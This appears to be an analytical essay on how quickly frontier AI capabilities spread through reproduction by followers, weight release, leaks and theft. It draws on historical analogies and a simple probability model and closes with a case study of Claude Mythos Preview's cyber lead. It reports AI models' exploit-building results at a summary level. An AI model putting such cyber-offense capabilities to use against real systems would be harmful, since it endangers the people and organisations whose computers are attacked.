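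For cyber skills, however, AISI found that the gap had narrowed. Open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind closed ones, compared with four to seven months in July 2026. AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest it had seen. No open model had matched those jumps by July, so the backward-looking gap could not yet show how long that would take.

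In June 2026, Dborin (2026) showed in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* how misleading a single index can be. The gap between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin then repeated the calculation for all 18 benchmarks with Artificial Analysis results. The average gap had stayed almost constant at just under five months, and much of the progress on the main index had come from coding. On 3 December, Raschka found a gap of 93 days on Artificial Analysis' other index.

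Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, thinks the gap is stable. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) estimated in February that it was about six months, and considered a lag of six to nine months by far the most likely future. Closed developers keep moving on to more valuable tasks, though every few months a strong open model appears and people announce that the gap has never been smaller. Lambert is surprised that the gap isn't growing, since the leading American companies have far more compute, data and users.

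Some observers expected the gap to grow by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, compared with a Mozilla estimate of three to six months for open-weight models in September. The nine-month figure is a projection. The article cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips, and predicts that American companies' new defences against distillation will slow Chinese developers further. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index in ways that put Chinese models further behind.

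Raschka's release-day gaps since 2024 (71, 130, 95 and 64 days for the four leading models mentioned above) show no clear trend. Taken with Dborin's flat average and the small change in Epoch's figures, they make Lambert's view the most plausible for general ability. The evidence of narrowing is better in coding and agent work, where open developers have concentrated. None of these figures can show whether *R* itself has changed. If GPT-4 and Fable 5 are typical, holding times have fallen by more than three months, which would have widened the gap by the same amount if nothing else had changed. Cloutier and colleagues cite these two models' holding times to answer critics who say the gap looks small only because American companies now spend longer on safety tests.

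### Benchmark tuning and real use

If developers of open models tune them for public benchmarks more than developers of closed models do, the true gap is larger than the measured one. Epoch AI accepts that this is likely, because open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. Lambert mentions widespread complaints that Alibaba had tuned its Qwen 3.5 model in this way.

A developer can also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. Scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested agent work or vision and none tested cyber skills or very long texts.

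Tests that developers are unlikely to have prepared for give some idea of how much of the gap tuning hides. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models answer questions about 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open models were about seven months behind on it. They were also about seven months behind on AISI's long exercises, while Epoch puts their lag in general ability at four months. Tuning might therefore hide around three months of the gap, though open models could simply be weaker at spatial reasoning and cyberattacks than at other things. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, which slightly exaggerates their lag.

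Practical experience also supports the objection. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' own benchmarks, but Cloutier and colleagues say the firm still prefers Fable for its daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks. @IT reports that K3 came third on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, but only tenth on the Vals Index, which is closer to practical work.

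Usage figures show that open models are good enough for a lot of paid work, but not that they are as good as the best closed ones. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, Chinese models' share of the text that businesses processed rose from 4.5% at the beginning of 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. But customers also care about price, and K3 costs about half as much to use as Opus 4.8. OpenRouter's customers also probably aren't typical, because businesses that want only Claude or GPT can buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

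RedMonk uses "good enough" as its standard. It considers the Claude and GPT models of November 2025 the first that were far more useful than earlier ones, and thinks open-weight models reached that level in April 2026, or July at the latest, a lag of five to eight months. By a similar standard, DeepSeek-R1 had not caught up in January 2025. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for.

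## Why historical analogies usually fit only one channel

Open and closed language models have competed for only a few years, so people who forecast the spread of AI often compare it to older technologies, especially nuclear weapons and free software. These two comparisons suggest opposite conclusions about how fast AI will spread. Only nine states have nuclear weapons more than 80 years after the first atomic test, while a free program can reach users all over the world within a day. The nuclear comparison is useful for reproducing a model's training and the software comparison for copying a released model, but each is misleading when applied to the other channel.

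### The two-cost argument

The argument has four premises.

1. Every technology has a cost of making the first working example and a cost of copying an example that already exists. Both include time, skill and materials as well as money.
2. For most physical technologies, copying takes nearly as much skill and material as making.
3. For most software, copying is free and making the program is no great barrier.
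4. A frontier AI model is very expensive to make and almost free to copy.

If all four are true, the history of a physical technology can help forecast reproduction, and the history of software can help forecast copying. Neither physical technologies nor software have the same combination of costs as a frontier model.

The cost of copying here means the cost to an outsider who has the example but not the maker's factories or staff. For a frontier model, this is very low compared with the cost of development, even if the outsider has to buy the chips to run it. A second copy on another set of chips requires no further engineering.

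The third premise has exceptions. A modern operating system takes thousands of engineers to build, and in this respect it is more like a frontier model than like most programs. But the second premise is the most open to doubt. Someone who has a working bomb design or a captured aircraft can avoid all the approaches that failed, so one would expect copying to be far cheaper.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined this question for nuclear weapons in a 1995 paper, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They distinguished explicit from tacit knowledge, and *Learning to Build the Bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. MacKenzie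 and Spinardi point out that copying a computer program is much easier than writing it, but that there is no reason in principle why re-creating tacit knowledge should be easier than creating it was.

Model weights are an odd case under these definitions. Engineers need a lot of tacit knowledge to produce them, but the result is a computer file. Anyone who copies the file gets the benefit of that knowledge without acquiring any of it.

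### The Soviet atomic bomb

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a description and detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb that the United States was about to test. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb on 29 August 1949. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, calls the two devices virtually identical in design.

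The same history estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to a newspaper report from the time, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The historian David Holloway believes the stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

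The Soviet team tested its bomb four years after Fuchs delivered the diagram. If he saved the team one to two years, it would otherwise have needed five or six. Detailed plans for a working bomb therefore cut the time by a fifth to a third.

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, wrote that espionage had let his team bypass many laborious phases of the work. But Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, recalled that his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Both could be right. MacKenzie and Spinardi think Fuchs's material gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. The team avoided some dead ends, but it still had to do the work on the approach that succeeded.

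Khariton initially asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. The plans did not show his engineers how to cast large blocks of explosive without flaws, or how to detonate them at exactly the same moment. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the Soviet Union also had to build an entire nuclear industry.

Britain had experienced people as well as plans. More than 20 members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could duplicate the American bomb. Duplicating it still took five years. For example, none of the Los Alamos veterans knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium. The explosive charges also shrank unevenly in their moulds, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. In 1944 British planners expected their whole atomic research establishment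 to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates.

| Country | Start | First atomic test | Years | Help with bomb design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | British scientists at Los Alamos |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Fuchs's diagram and description |
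| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Some shredded but legible Soviet notes |

Every later nuclear weapons programme took longer than the first. This is weaker support for the second premise than it seems, because the dates cover producing plutonium or enriched uranium as well as designing the bomb, and the countries differed in wealth and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can tell from these dates how long the design work alone would have taken.

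Two other cases partly separate design from material. The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, opened in 1952 with access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos and to the national supply of nuclear material. Its first two bombs failed. Dennis treats this as evidence of missing tacit knowledge, but Livermore had deliberately tried an unusual design, so the failures are weaker evidence of how hard it would have been to copy a proven one.

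Pakistan is a better test. Dennis cites, with some caution, news reports that China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two in 1982. He thinks the gift did little to speed up the Pakistani programme. American officials said Pakistan had needed several years to master the design, and one pointed out that having instructions doesn't mean being able to carry them out.

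Most later nuclear powers moved from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first thermonuclear one, while China took three, the Soviet Union four, Britain five and France eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter most for the first step into nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's quick progress from V3 to R1 has a similar explanation.

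Fuchs's diagram was the equivalent of a stolen training recipe, and it is good evidence that a recipe saves a follower some time but leaves most of the work to do. Nothing in the history of the bomb resembles the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can make thousands of copies of the weights, while a spy who stole a bomb would have given Stalin only one.

### The Tu-4

The Soviet Union copied the American B-29 bomber from complete examples. Three damaged or stray B-29s had landed in the Soviet Far East during the war with Japan, and a fourth had crashed there. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft exactly.

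Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes how Tupolev's team copied the American B-29. The team took one bomber apart, kept another for reference and flew a third to collect data and train crews. Soviet mills could not produce aluminium sheet in American thicknesses, so engineers had to work out for each part whether slightly thicker or thinner sheet would do. They also had to identify unfamiliar plastics and copy the analogue computers that aimed the guns. CBS News reports that workers at 900 factories and research institutes measured about 105,000 parts and produced 40,000 drawings.

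The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. Boeing had taken about two years from receiving the order for prototypes in 1940 to the B-29's first flight in September 1942. This comparison makes Boeing look a little faster than it was, because its prototype was far from ready for service, while the Soviet team was copying a finished aircraft. Still, the Tu-4, like the bomb, is evidence that copying a complex machine can take about as long as developing the original.

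Tupolev's case is the closest of the physical cases to distillation. He had the advantage of being able to inspect every part, while someone distilling a closed model sees only its answers. Both kinds of copier have to build their own version from their own materials, and need some ability to start with. Tupolev already had a suitable engine because Soviet factories had made American engines under licence for years.

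According to the magazine, the Tu-4 project also modernised the whole Soviet aircraft industry, down to its smallest suppliers. Tupolev designed a passenger version too, which flew six months before the bomber did. Similarly, a developer that trains a student model learns things it can use for its next one.

The parallel fails for the captured aircraft themselves. The Soviet air force flew one of its B-29s for almost a decade, much as a company might run a model it has downloaded. But it could not duplicate the aircraft the way a company can duplicate a model. Soviet factories had to build each of the more than 270 Tu-4s that the air force had by 1950.

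### Why advanced weapons became harder to imitate

Soviet engineers copied the best American bomber in two years. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that advanced weapons have become harder to copy, even for states with better spies and computers, because the weapons are far more complex. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to make its fighters as good as American ones, despite extensive industrial espionage.

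*Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), an interview, explains why stolen designs are not enough to copy advanced military technology. An imitator now needs a much more advanced industry to begin with, and the know-how is spread across so many people that no single engineer could hand it over. Stolen designs may be out of date or leave out how to produce a material. A tiny impurity in a turbine blade or a badly tightened fastener can destroy an aircraft. China had worked on one type of jet engine since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion in the previous decade, but its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests.

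There are objections to generalising from fighters. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that governments still rely on export controls, intellectual-property law and anti-proliferation treaties. The treaties exist because technical difficulty alone does not keep some weapons from spreading. The article also notes that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which countries can obtain weapons they cannot make. Gady raised the related point that cheap missiles can threaten a $13 billion aircraft carrier. Mauro Gilli agreed, but replied that China was still building carriers and fighters, so it evidently didn't think missiles were enough.

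A state that buys a fighter jet is somewhere between a customer of a closed model and someone who downloads an open one. It has the aircraft, but it depends on the seller for spare parts and can't make another. Military analysts have therefore long had reason to distinguish having a weapon from being able to build it.

Frontier training has some of the features that Gilli and Gilli describe, especially know-how spread across large teams. But developers have reproduced AI models in months, and the delay does not seem to be growing. One likely reason is that AI developers can buy or rent chips like the leader's and use much of the same free software. They can also recover from mistakes more easily. Meta's engineers could go back to a saved version of OPT-175B when training went wrong, but an engine that explodes cannot be restored. The warning from the fighter case is most relevant to a future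 in which leaders keep more of their methods private and make their own hardware.

None of this applies to copying weights, which involves no parts to machine and no tolerances to get wrong.

### PGP and EternalBlue

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email strongly enough to keep governments from reading it. People posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. US law then classed strong encryption as a munition that nobody could export without a licence, and in 1993 federal investigators opened a criminal case against Zimmermann. They dropped it in early 1996 without charging him. By then people all over the world had copies of the program, and a conviction would not have removed them.

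The copying of PGP closely resembles the LLaMA leak. But Zimmermann had written the first version largely by himself, using mathematics already published by others, and he released the source code too. A foreign government without a copy could have asked a few programmers to write an equivalent. Export controls on PGP were bound to fail because the program was easy both to copy and to recreate. Controls on frontier AI are not necessarily as hopeless, since a government that cannot stop people from copying a released model may still be able to limit who can train one.

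EternalBlue is a closer analogy for a frontier model. The US National Security Agency developed this exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, to break into Windows computers. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. On 12 May, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread by itself from computer to computer, locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. Another destructive attack, NotPetya, used the same exploit in June.

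The NSA's exploit took rare skill to make, but the people behind WannaCry got it without needing that skill. Getting it did not teach them how to find another flaw of that quality, just as downloading a model does not teach someone how to train a better one. They also had to write the rest of the program, which suggests that some time can pass between getting a capability and using it, even when the copying is instant.

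The comparison fails because a vendor can reduce the value of every copy of an exploit at once, including copies it knows nothing about. Microsoft had already published a fix on 14 March, a month before the leak, and EternalBlue did not work on computers that had installed the fix. Nobody can reduce the value of every copy of a downloaded language model in this way, although defenders can fix particular flaws that the model might help an attacker find. An exploit is also useful for only one narrow task, while a model can do thousands.

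### Cases that come close to fitting both channels

A full analogy would need something expensive to make and cheap to copy that other people also want to reproduce. The table compares four candidates.

| Case | Expensive to make? | Cheap to copy? | Do others reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | No | Yes, once someone publishes it | Yes |
| Films | Yes | Yes | They have no need to |
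| Ordinary wheat varieties | Fairly | Yes, but over several seasons | Yes |
| Hybrid maize varieties | Fairly | Only for someone who has the parent lines | Yes |

#### Public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1970 that this was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different one in 1974. GCHQ kept all three results secret.

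Researchers in the United States then made the same discoveries without knowing about the British work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, together with a method like Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a method like Cocks's in 1977. The reproduction lags were six years for Ellis's idea, two years for Williamson's method and four years for Cocks's.

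GCHQ did not reveal until 1997 that it had invented public-key cryptography before the Americans. For two decades, outsiders studying the history would have thought the Americans were first and seen no lag to measure. DeepMind's year of silence about Gopher also hid a reproduction, though in that case the follower kept quiet rather than the originator.

This case is useful because it includes independent discovery, secrecy and then very fast copying of published work. It is a poor match on cost, because the discoveries took unusual insight from a handful of people, which no amount of money would have guaranteed. Once the papers were out, a competent programmer could write a working program from them, so copying the idea was almost the same as being able to make the product.

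#### Films

A big film can cost as much to make as a frontier model, and a digital copy costs almost nothing. In 2009 an unfinished copy of *X-Men Origins: Wolverine* leaked online about a month before its cinema release. The studio could pursue the people who uploaded it, but it could not get the copies back. Film piracy is therefore a good guide to how a leak spreads, and to how much better the law works against companies than individuals.

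The film piracy analogy doesn't extend to reproduction, because people want to see a particular film. If a rival studio spent the same money on another story about the same sort of hero, pirates would still want the original, so no studio needs to remake a rival's film scene by scene. But a company that uses AI to write software doesn't care whose model it is, as long as it does the work, so a developer has a reason to match a rival's model.

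Comparing models to films also makes distillation look more powerful than it is. Recording a model's answers doesn't capture the whole model, whereas recording a film from the screen captures the whole film, because the film is only what appears on the screen.

#### Crop varieties

Breeding a new variety of wheat typically takes about a decade of crossing plants and testing the results. A farmer can copy it by sowing some of the harvest the following year, because wheat largely fertilises itself and its offspring have nearly the same traits. If each kilogram of seed yields 30 kilograms of grain, one kilogram could become 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 kilograms after three seasons, enough to sow about 200 hectares. This is slower than downloading a model, but seed, like a model, is both the product and the means of copying it.

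Rival breeders can also produce a variety that does equally well in the same fields. Plant-variety laws in many countries let them use a competitor's protected variety to develop a new one. This is quite similar to further training on released weights, since the breeder builds on years of someone else's work, often for much less than the original cost.

Hybrid maize is more like a closed model. A seed company crosses two parent lines to produce plants that yield much more than either parent. Seed saved from these plants grows into a weaker, uneven crop, so farmers buy new seed every year. The company keeps the parent lines to itself. In 2011 a field manager in Iowa found Mo Hailong, an employee of a Chinese seed company, digging in a field where an American company grew parent lines. American prosecutors estimated the loss of one parent line at five to eight years of research and at least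 $30 million. Mo pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to steal trade secrets. Stealing parent lines is about as close as any physical theft comes to stealing weights, because the thief can keep producing the commercial seed indefinitely.

Crop varieties fit both channels better than the other cases do, but they are a poor guide to speed. Plants multiply only once or twice a year, and a variety that does well in Iowa may fail in Alabama, while a model works equally well in either state. Breeding also costs far less than frontier training, and its minimum duration depends on how fast plants grow. Within AI, both channels operated at once with AlphaFold 3.

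### Adoption curves measure something else

Economists know hybrid maize better from Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of how quickly farmers in different parts of the United States switched to it. In each area the share of land planted with hybrids followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. In Iowa the share went from about 10% to 90% in around four years in the 1930s. Many writers on new technology, including AI, have borrowed this kind of curve.

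The adoption curve for hybrid corn measures only how many farmers used the seed. Iowa farmers who switched to hybrids had neither the parent lines nor the ability to breed them, so use could approach 100% while only a few companies could make the seed. Similarly, an S-curve fitted to the number of people using AI models doesn't measure how many organizations can train them.

Griliches partly separated supply from demand. He found that southern states started later largely because seed companies had not yet bred hybrids suited to them, and that how fast farmers then switched depended mainly on how much they stood to gain. We can therefore learn something about making from the date an adoption curve starts, but very little from its slope, which is what people usually quote.

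### The debate about nuclear analogies

Experts and officials regularly compare advanced AI with early nuclear weapons, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Several heads of AI companies, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* cites their proposals and argues that they are mistaken.

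Much of the disagreement is about whether AI has anything like plutonium, an essential ingredient that a few governments can control. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that advanced chips come close. Few actors have enough of them to build frontier models, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply. AI Frontiers replies that smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, that Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and that better algorithms can partly replace chips.

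The last objection is the strongest. A bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, and this has changed little in decades, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Chip controls therefore delay followers but don't shut them out permanently. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can delay followers, so the two sides differ mainly on whether a delay of a few years is worth having.

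Supporters and critics agree more about what happens after a model is released. NPSGlobal's *The Blind Spot in AI Governance* applies lessons from nuclear non-proliferation to open-weight models, which it describes as having no "kill switches". But most non-proliferation tools depend on physical objects. Inspectors can weigh a country's plutonium and notice if some is missing, but if a thief copies a file of weights, the original is still there. Reactors and centrifuges are also hard to move across a border unnoticed, as Klyman and Piliero point out, while a model can be sent over the internet.

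Klyman and Piliero come closest to separating the two channels. They think governments can use control over compute to limit who builds the most advanced models, but that preventing a finished model from spreading will be "next to impossible". The second claim is accurate for a model that someone has already published, but too strong for a closed model, because its developer can still protect the weights.

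AI Frontiers adds a difference that affects both channels. Even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of an AI model depends on how good it is. A stolen bomb design from 1945 would still be dangerous today, but stolen weights from 2023 would be of little use to a state trying to compete at the frontier. Those weights might still be good enough for a criminal who needs only a particular task done, so this difference is more reassuring about rivalry between states than about misuse.

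The fact that only nine countries have nuclear weapons reflects restraint at least as much as difficulty, though supporters of the analogy sometimes take it as proof that the bomb is hard to make. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that most countries weighed the pros and cons and decided not to build one. There is less reason to expect such restraint with AI, because a company that matches a rival's model can sell it.

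### The debate about open-source software

In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, compared his company's Llama models with Linux, an open-source operating system whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. Linux began as a student's project in 1991 and overtook closed rivals because so many people could improve it. Zuckerberg expected open models to do the same.

The analogy to Linux holds for copying. People can download Llama as easily as Linux, and neither developer can take a copy back. Companies have also built on open models, much as they have on Linux. Cursor, for example, built Composer on one.

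The weakness of comparing Llama to Linux is that a copy of Linux is enough to make the next version, while training the next Llama takes more than a copy of the current weights. Linux comes with its source code, which a programmer can read, correct and turn into a working system on an ordinary computer within hours.

Security also works differently, because a programmer who finds a flaw in Linux can point to the faulty line and publish a correction, but nobody can read billions of model weights this way.

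A better software comparison for most open-weight models is a free program released without its source code. Anyone can run and share it, and skilled users can modify it to some extent, but users depend on the developer for a substantially new version unless they can write their own.

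## Forecasting with two channels instead of one

For many purposes, what matters is when a capability becomes public, meaning that anyone can download the weights of a model that has it. This happens at the earliest of three events: the original developer releases its weights, the weights leak onto the internet, or a follower reproduces the capability and releases its own model. With followers numbered from 1 to *n*:

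*T*(public) = min(*T*(release), *T*(leak), *R*₁ + *D*₁, …, *R*ₙ + *D*ₙ)

*R* is the time a follower takes to reproduce the capability, and *D* is the further time it takes to publish the weights. If it never publishes them, *D* is infinite and the follower has no effect on the date, though it still adds one more holder of the capability without adding a public copy.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer will not release its model this year. Three followers each have a 50% chance of reproducing the capability within 12 months. A follower that succeeds has a 60% chance of also releasing its weights in that time. The original weights have a 1% chance of leaking to the public each month. These figures are invented, and for now the events are independent.

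Each follower has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of publishing an equivalent model within the year, so the chance that none of them does is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The chance of 12 months without a leak is 0.99¹², or 88.6%. Multiplying the two gives a 30.4% chance that no public copy exists at the end of the year, and so about a 70% chance that one does.

If the chance of release falls to 10%, perhaps because the followers' government has become nervous about open weights, each follower's chance of publishing falls to 5%, and the chance of a public copy falls to about 24%. The followers are still just as good at training models, so in both cases there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of them has the capability by the end of the year. Someone who forecasts "diffusion" with one number has to choose between the chance that a follower has the capability and the chance that a public copy exists.

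The leak also matters more when followers are unlikely to publish, adding about ten percentage points instead of four.

If the monthly risks are constant, the median time to a public copy is seven months in the first case and two and a half years in the second. Constant risks are unrealistic for reproduction, because no follower can finish a training run in the first few weeks, but the size of the difference is still informative.

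### When followers succeed or fail together

Real followers are not independent. Three Chinese companies may rely on the same scarce chips, learn from the same American models and answer to the same regulator. The next table changes the invented example in two ways but keeps each follower's average chances at 50% and 60%.

Suppose the capability depends on a method that has a 50% chance of being easy to guess. If it is easy, each follower has a 90% chance of reproducing the capability, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. Alternatively, suppose one government decides whether all three may publish.

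| Assumption | At least one follower reproduces | Public copy by month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything independent | 88% | 70% |
| Followers share the same obstacle to reproduction | 64% | 59% |
| One decision on release covers all three | 88% | 58% |
| Both | 64% | 45% |

Shared causes lower the chance of at least one success because the followers' failures tend to coincide. They also make it more likely that several succeed. The chance that all three followers reproduce the capability rises from 12.5% to 36.5% when they share the obstacle. A forecaster who treats ten possible followers as independent will therefore be much too confident that at least one will publish.

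Events can also influence each other directly. A leak of training code would help every follower, and a developer that sees a rival about to publish may decide it has little to lose by releasing its own weights.

### Theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes a theft of weights. Chinese intelligence has been collecting the algorithmic secrets of OpenBrain, a fictional American company. It thinks it could steal the weights too, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. In February 2027 it steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model.

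The theft immediately gives China a frontier model but does not make the model public. China does not stay level with OpenBrain for long, because OpenBrain has more computing power and soon builds Agent-3.

A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of a theft separately from the chance that the thief publishes the weights. If the invented example also includes a 2% monthly risk of secret theft, the chance that someone steals the weights within the year is 21.5%. If thieves publish only one time in 20, theft raises the chance of a public copy by less than one percentage point. But for a government worried about one rival state, the 21.5% may be the most important number in the forecast.

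### Adaptation buffers and preparation time

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay on AI misuse. The buffer is the time between when a few leading developers first have a capability and when falling costs bring it to many more people. Toner thinks trying to stop the spread altogether is the wrong approach, and that governments should use the buffer to make society harder to harm.

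AISI uses a similar idea, "preparation time", in its study of cyberattack skills. This is the time that defenders with access to the best closed models have to act before the same capabilities become available without the same safeguards. It may be shorter than Toner's buffer, because a developer can have a model for months before any outside defender can use it.

Both periods end when the capability gets out, so they depend on release decisions and security as well as on how fast followers can train. They are also uncertain, so defenders should not plan for the median. With constant risks, the invented example gives a 10% chance of a public copy within about one month if followers are likely to publish, and within 4.6 months if they aren't. A hospital that needs a year to replace its old systems would probably be too late in the first case and would be taking a real risk in the second.

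### How long Claude Mythos Preview stayed ahead

Anthropic tested this idea when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Soon afterwards, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think-tank IAPS, forecast that adversaries could reach the same level by November 2026 "or sooner". It got this date by adding the estimated seven-month lag of Chinese models to the announcement date.

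Zhipu AI announced the most serious challenger, GLM-5.3, on August 14 and held back the weights for another two weeks for safety checks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu gave only selected security partners access in the meantime. Reproduction and release were therefore briefly separate events.

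If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, Glasswing's members had a little under five months to prepare. Toner's buffer was about six months, because it began when Anthropic's own staff first used the model in February.

Whether it is a match depends on the task. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported on 1 July that the older GLM-5.2 was already in roughly the same range at finding software flaws, which would put the match in June. For turning flaws into working attacks, the best evidence is Anthropic's own test on the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 did almost as well as Mythos Preview on that test, and by that standard the match came in August.

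Kumari gives two more of Anthropic's results. In a session with human researchers, GLM-5.3 chained several previously unknown browser flaws into an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, given public information about two known flaws, built a working attack from them in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees.

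Wider tests are less favourable to GLM-5.3. Barry found it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, which would put it at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The US government's testers at CAISI put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a similar though not identical test. KrASIA reports that Zhipu itself accepts that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and checking flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations.

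In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. AISI's July study of open models came out too early to show how far GLM-5.3 would get.

More recent results strengthen the case for open models but don't settle it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test by the Israeli firm A Security, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in a set of web applications and GLM-5.3 found 86%. Both matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. But the test included no Anthropic model, and finding planted flaws in web applications is a narrower task than taking over a browser.

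IAPS's forecast was about right. An open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview before November 2026 on a test of building attacks on one important target, but by the end of that month broader tests did not clearly show a match across cyber operations as a whole.

An average lag would have been a poor guide to the timing of this match. In late July, Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had scored 32.2% on a British and American test, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. K3 was then the best open-weight model at cyber tasks that CAISI had tested. Only three weeks later, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, with a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, the benchmark in question. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4%. (Zhipu ran its own tests, so the scores may not be strictly comparable with CAISI's.)

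Zhipu made this jump without training a new base model. It says all the gains came from more reinforcement learning and from synthetic practice environments. The company described the cyber skills as emergent, though Axios reports that it deliberately had the model practise cyber tasks. Either way, a forecaster who assumed that followers would first have to train a much bigger model would have expected the jump to take longer.

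### Whether the delay was worth having

In June, the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos on a desktop computer. Uren called trying to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and said policy should concentrate on making computer systems harder to attack.

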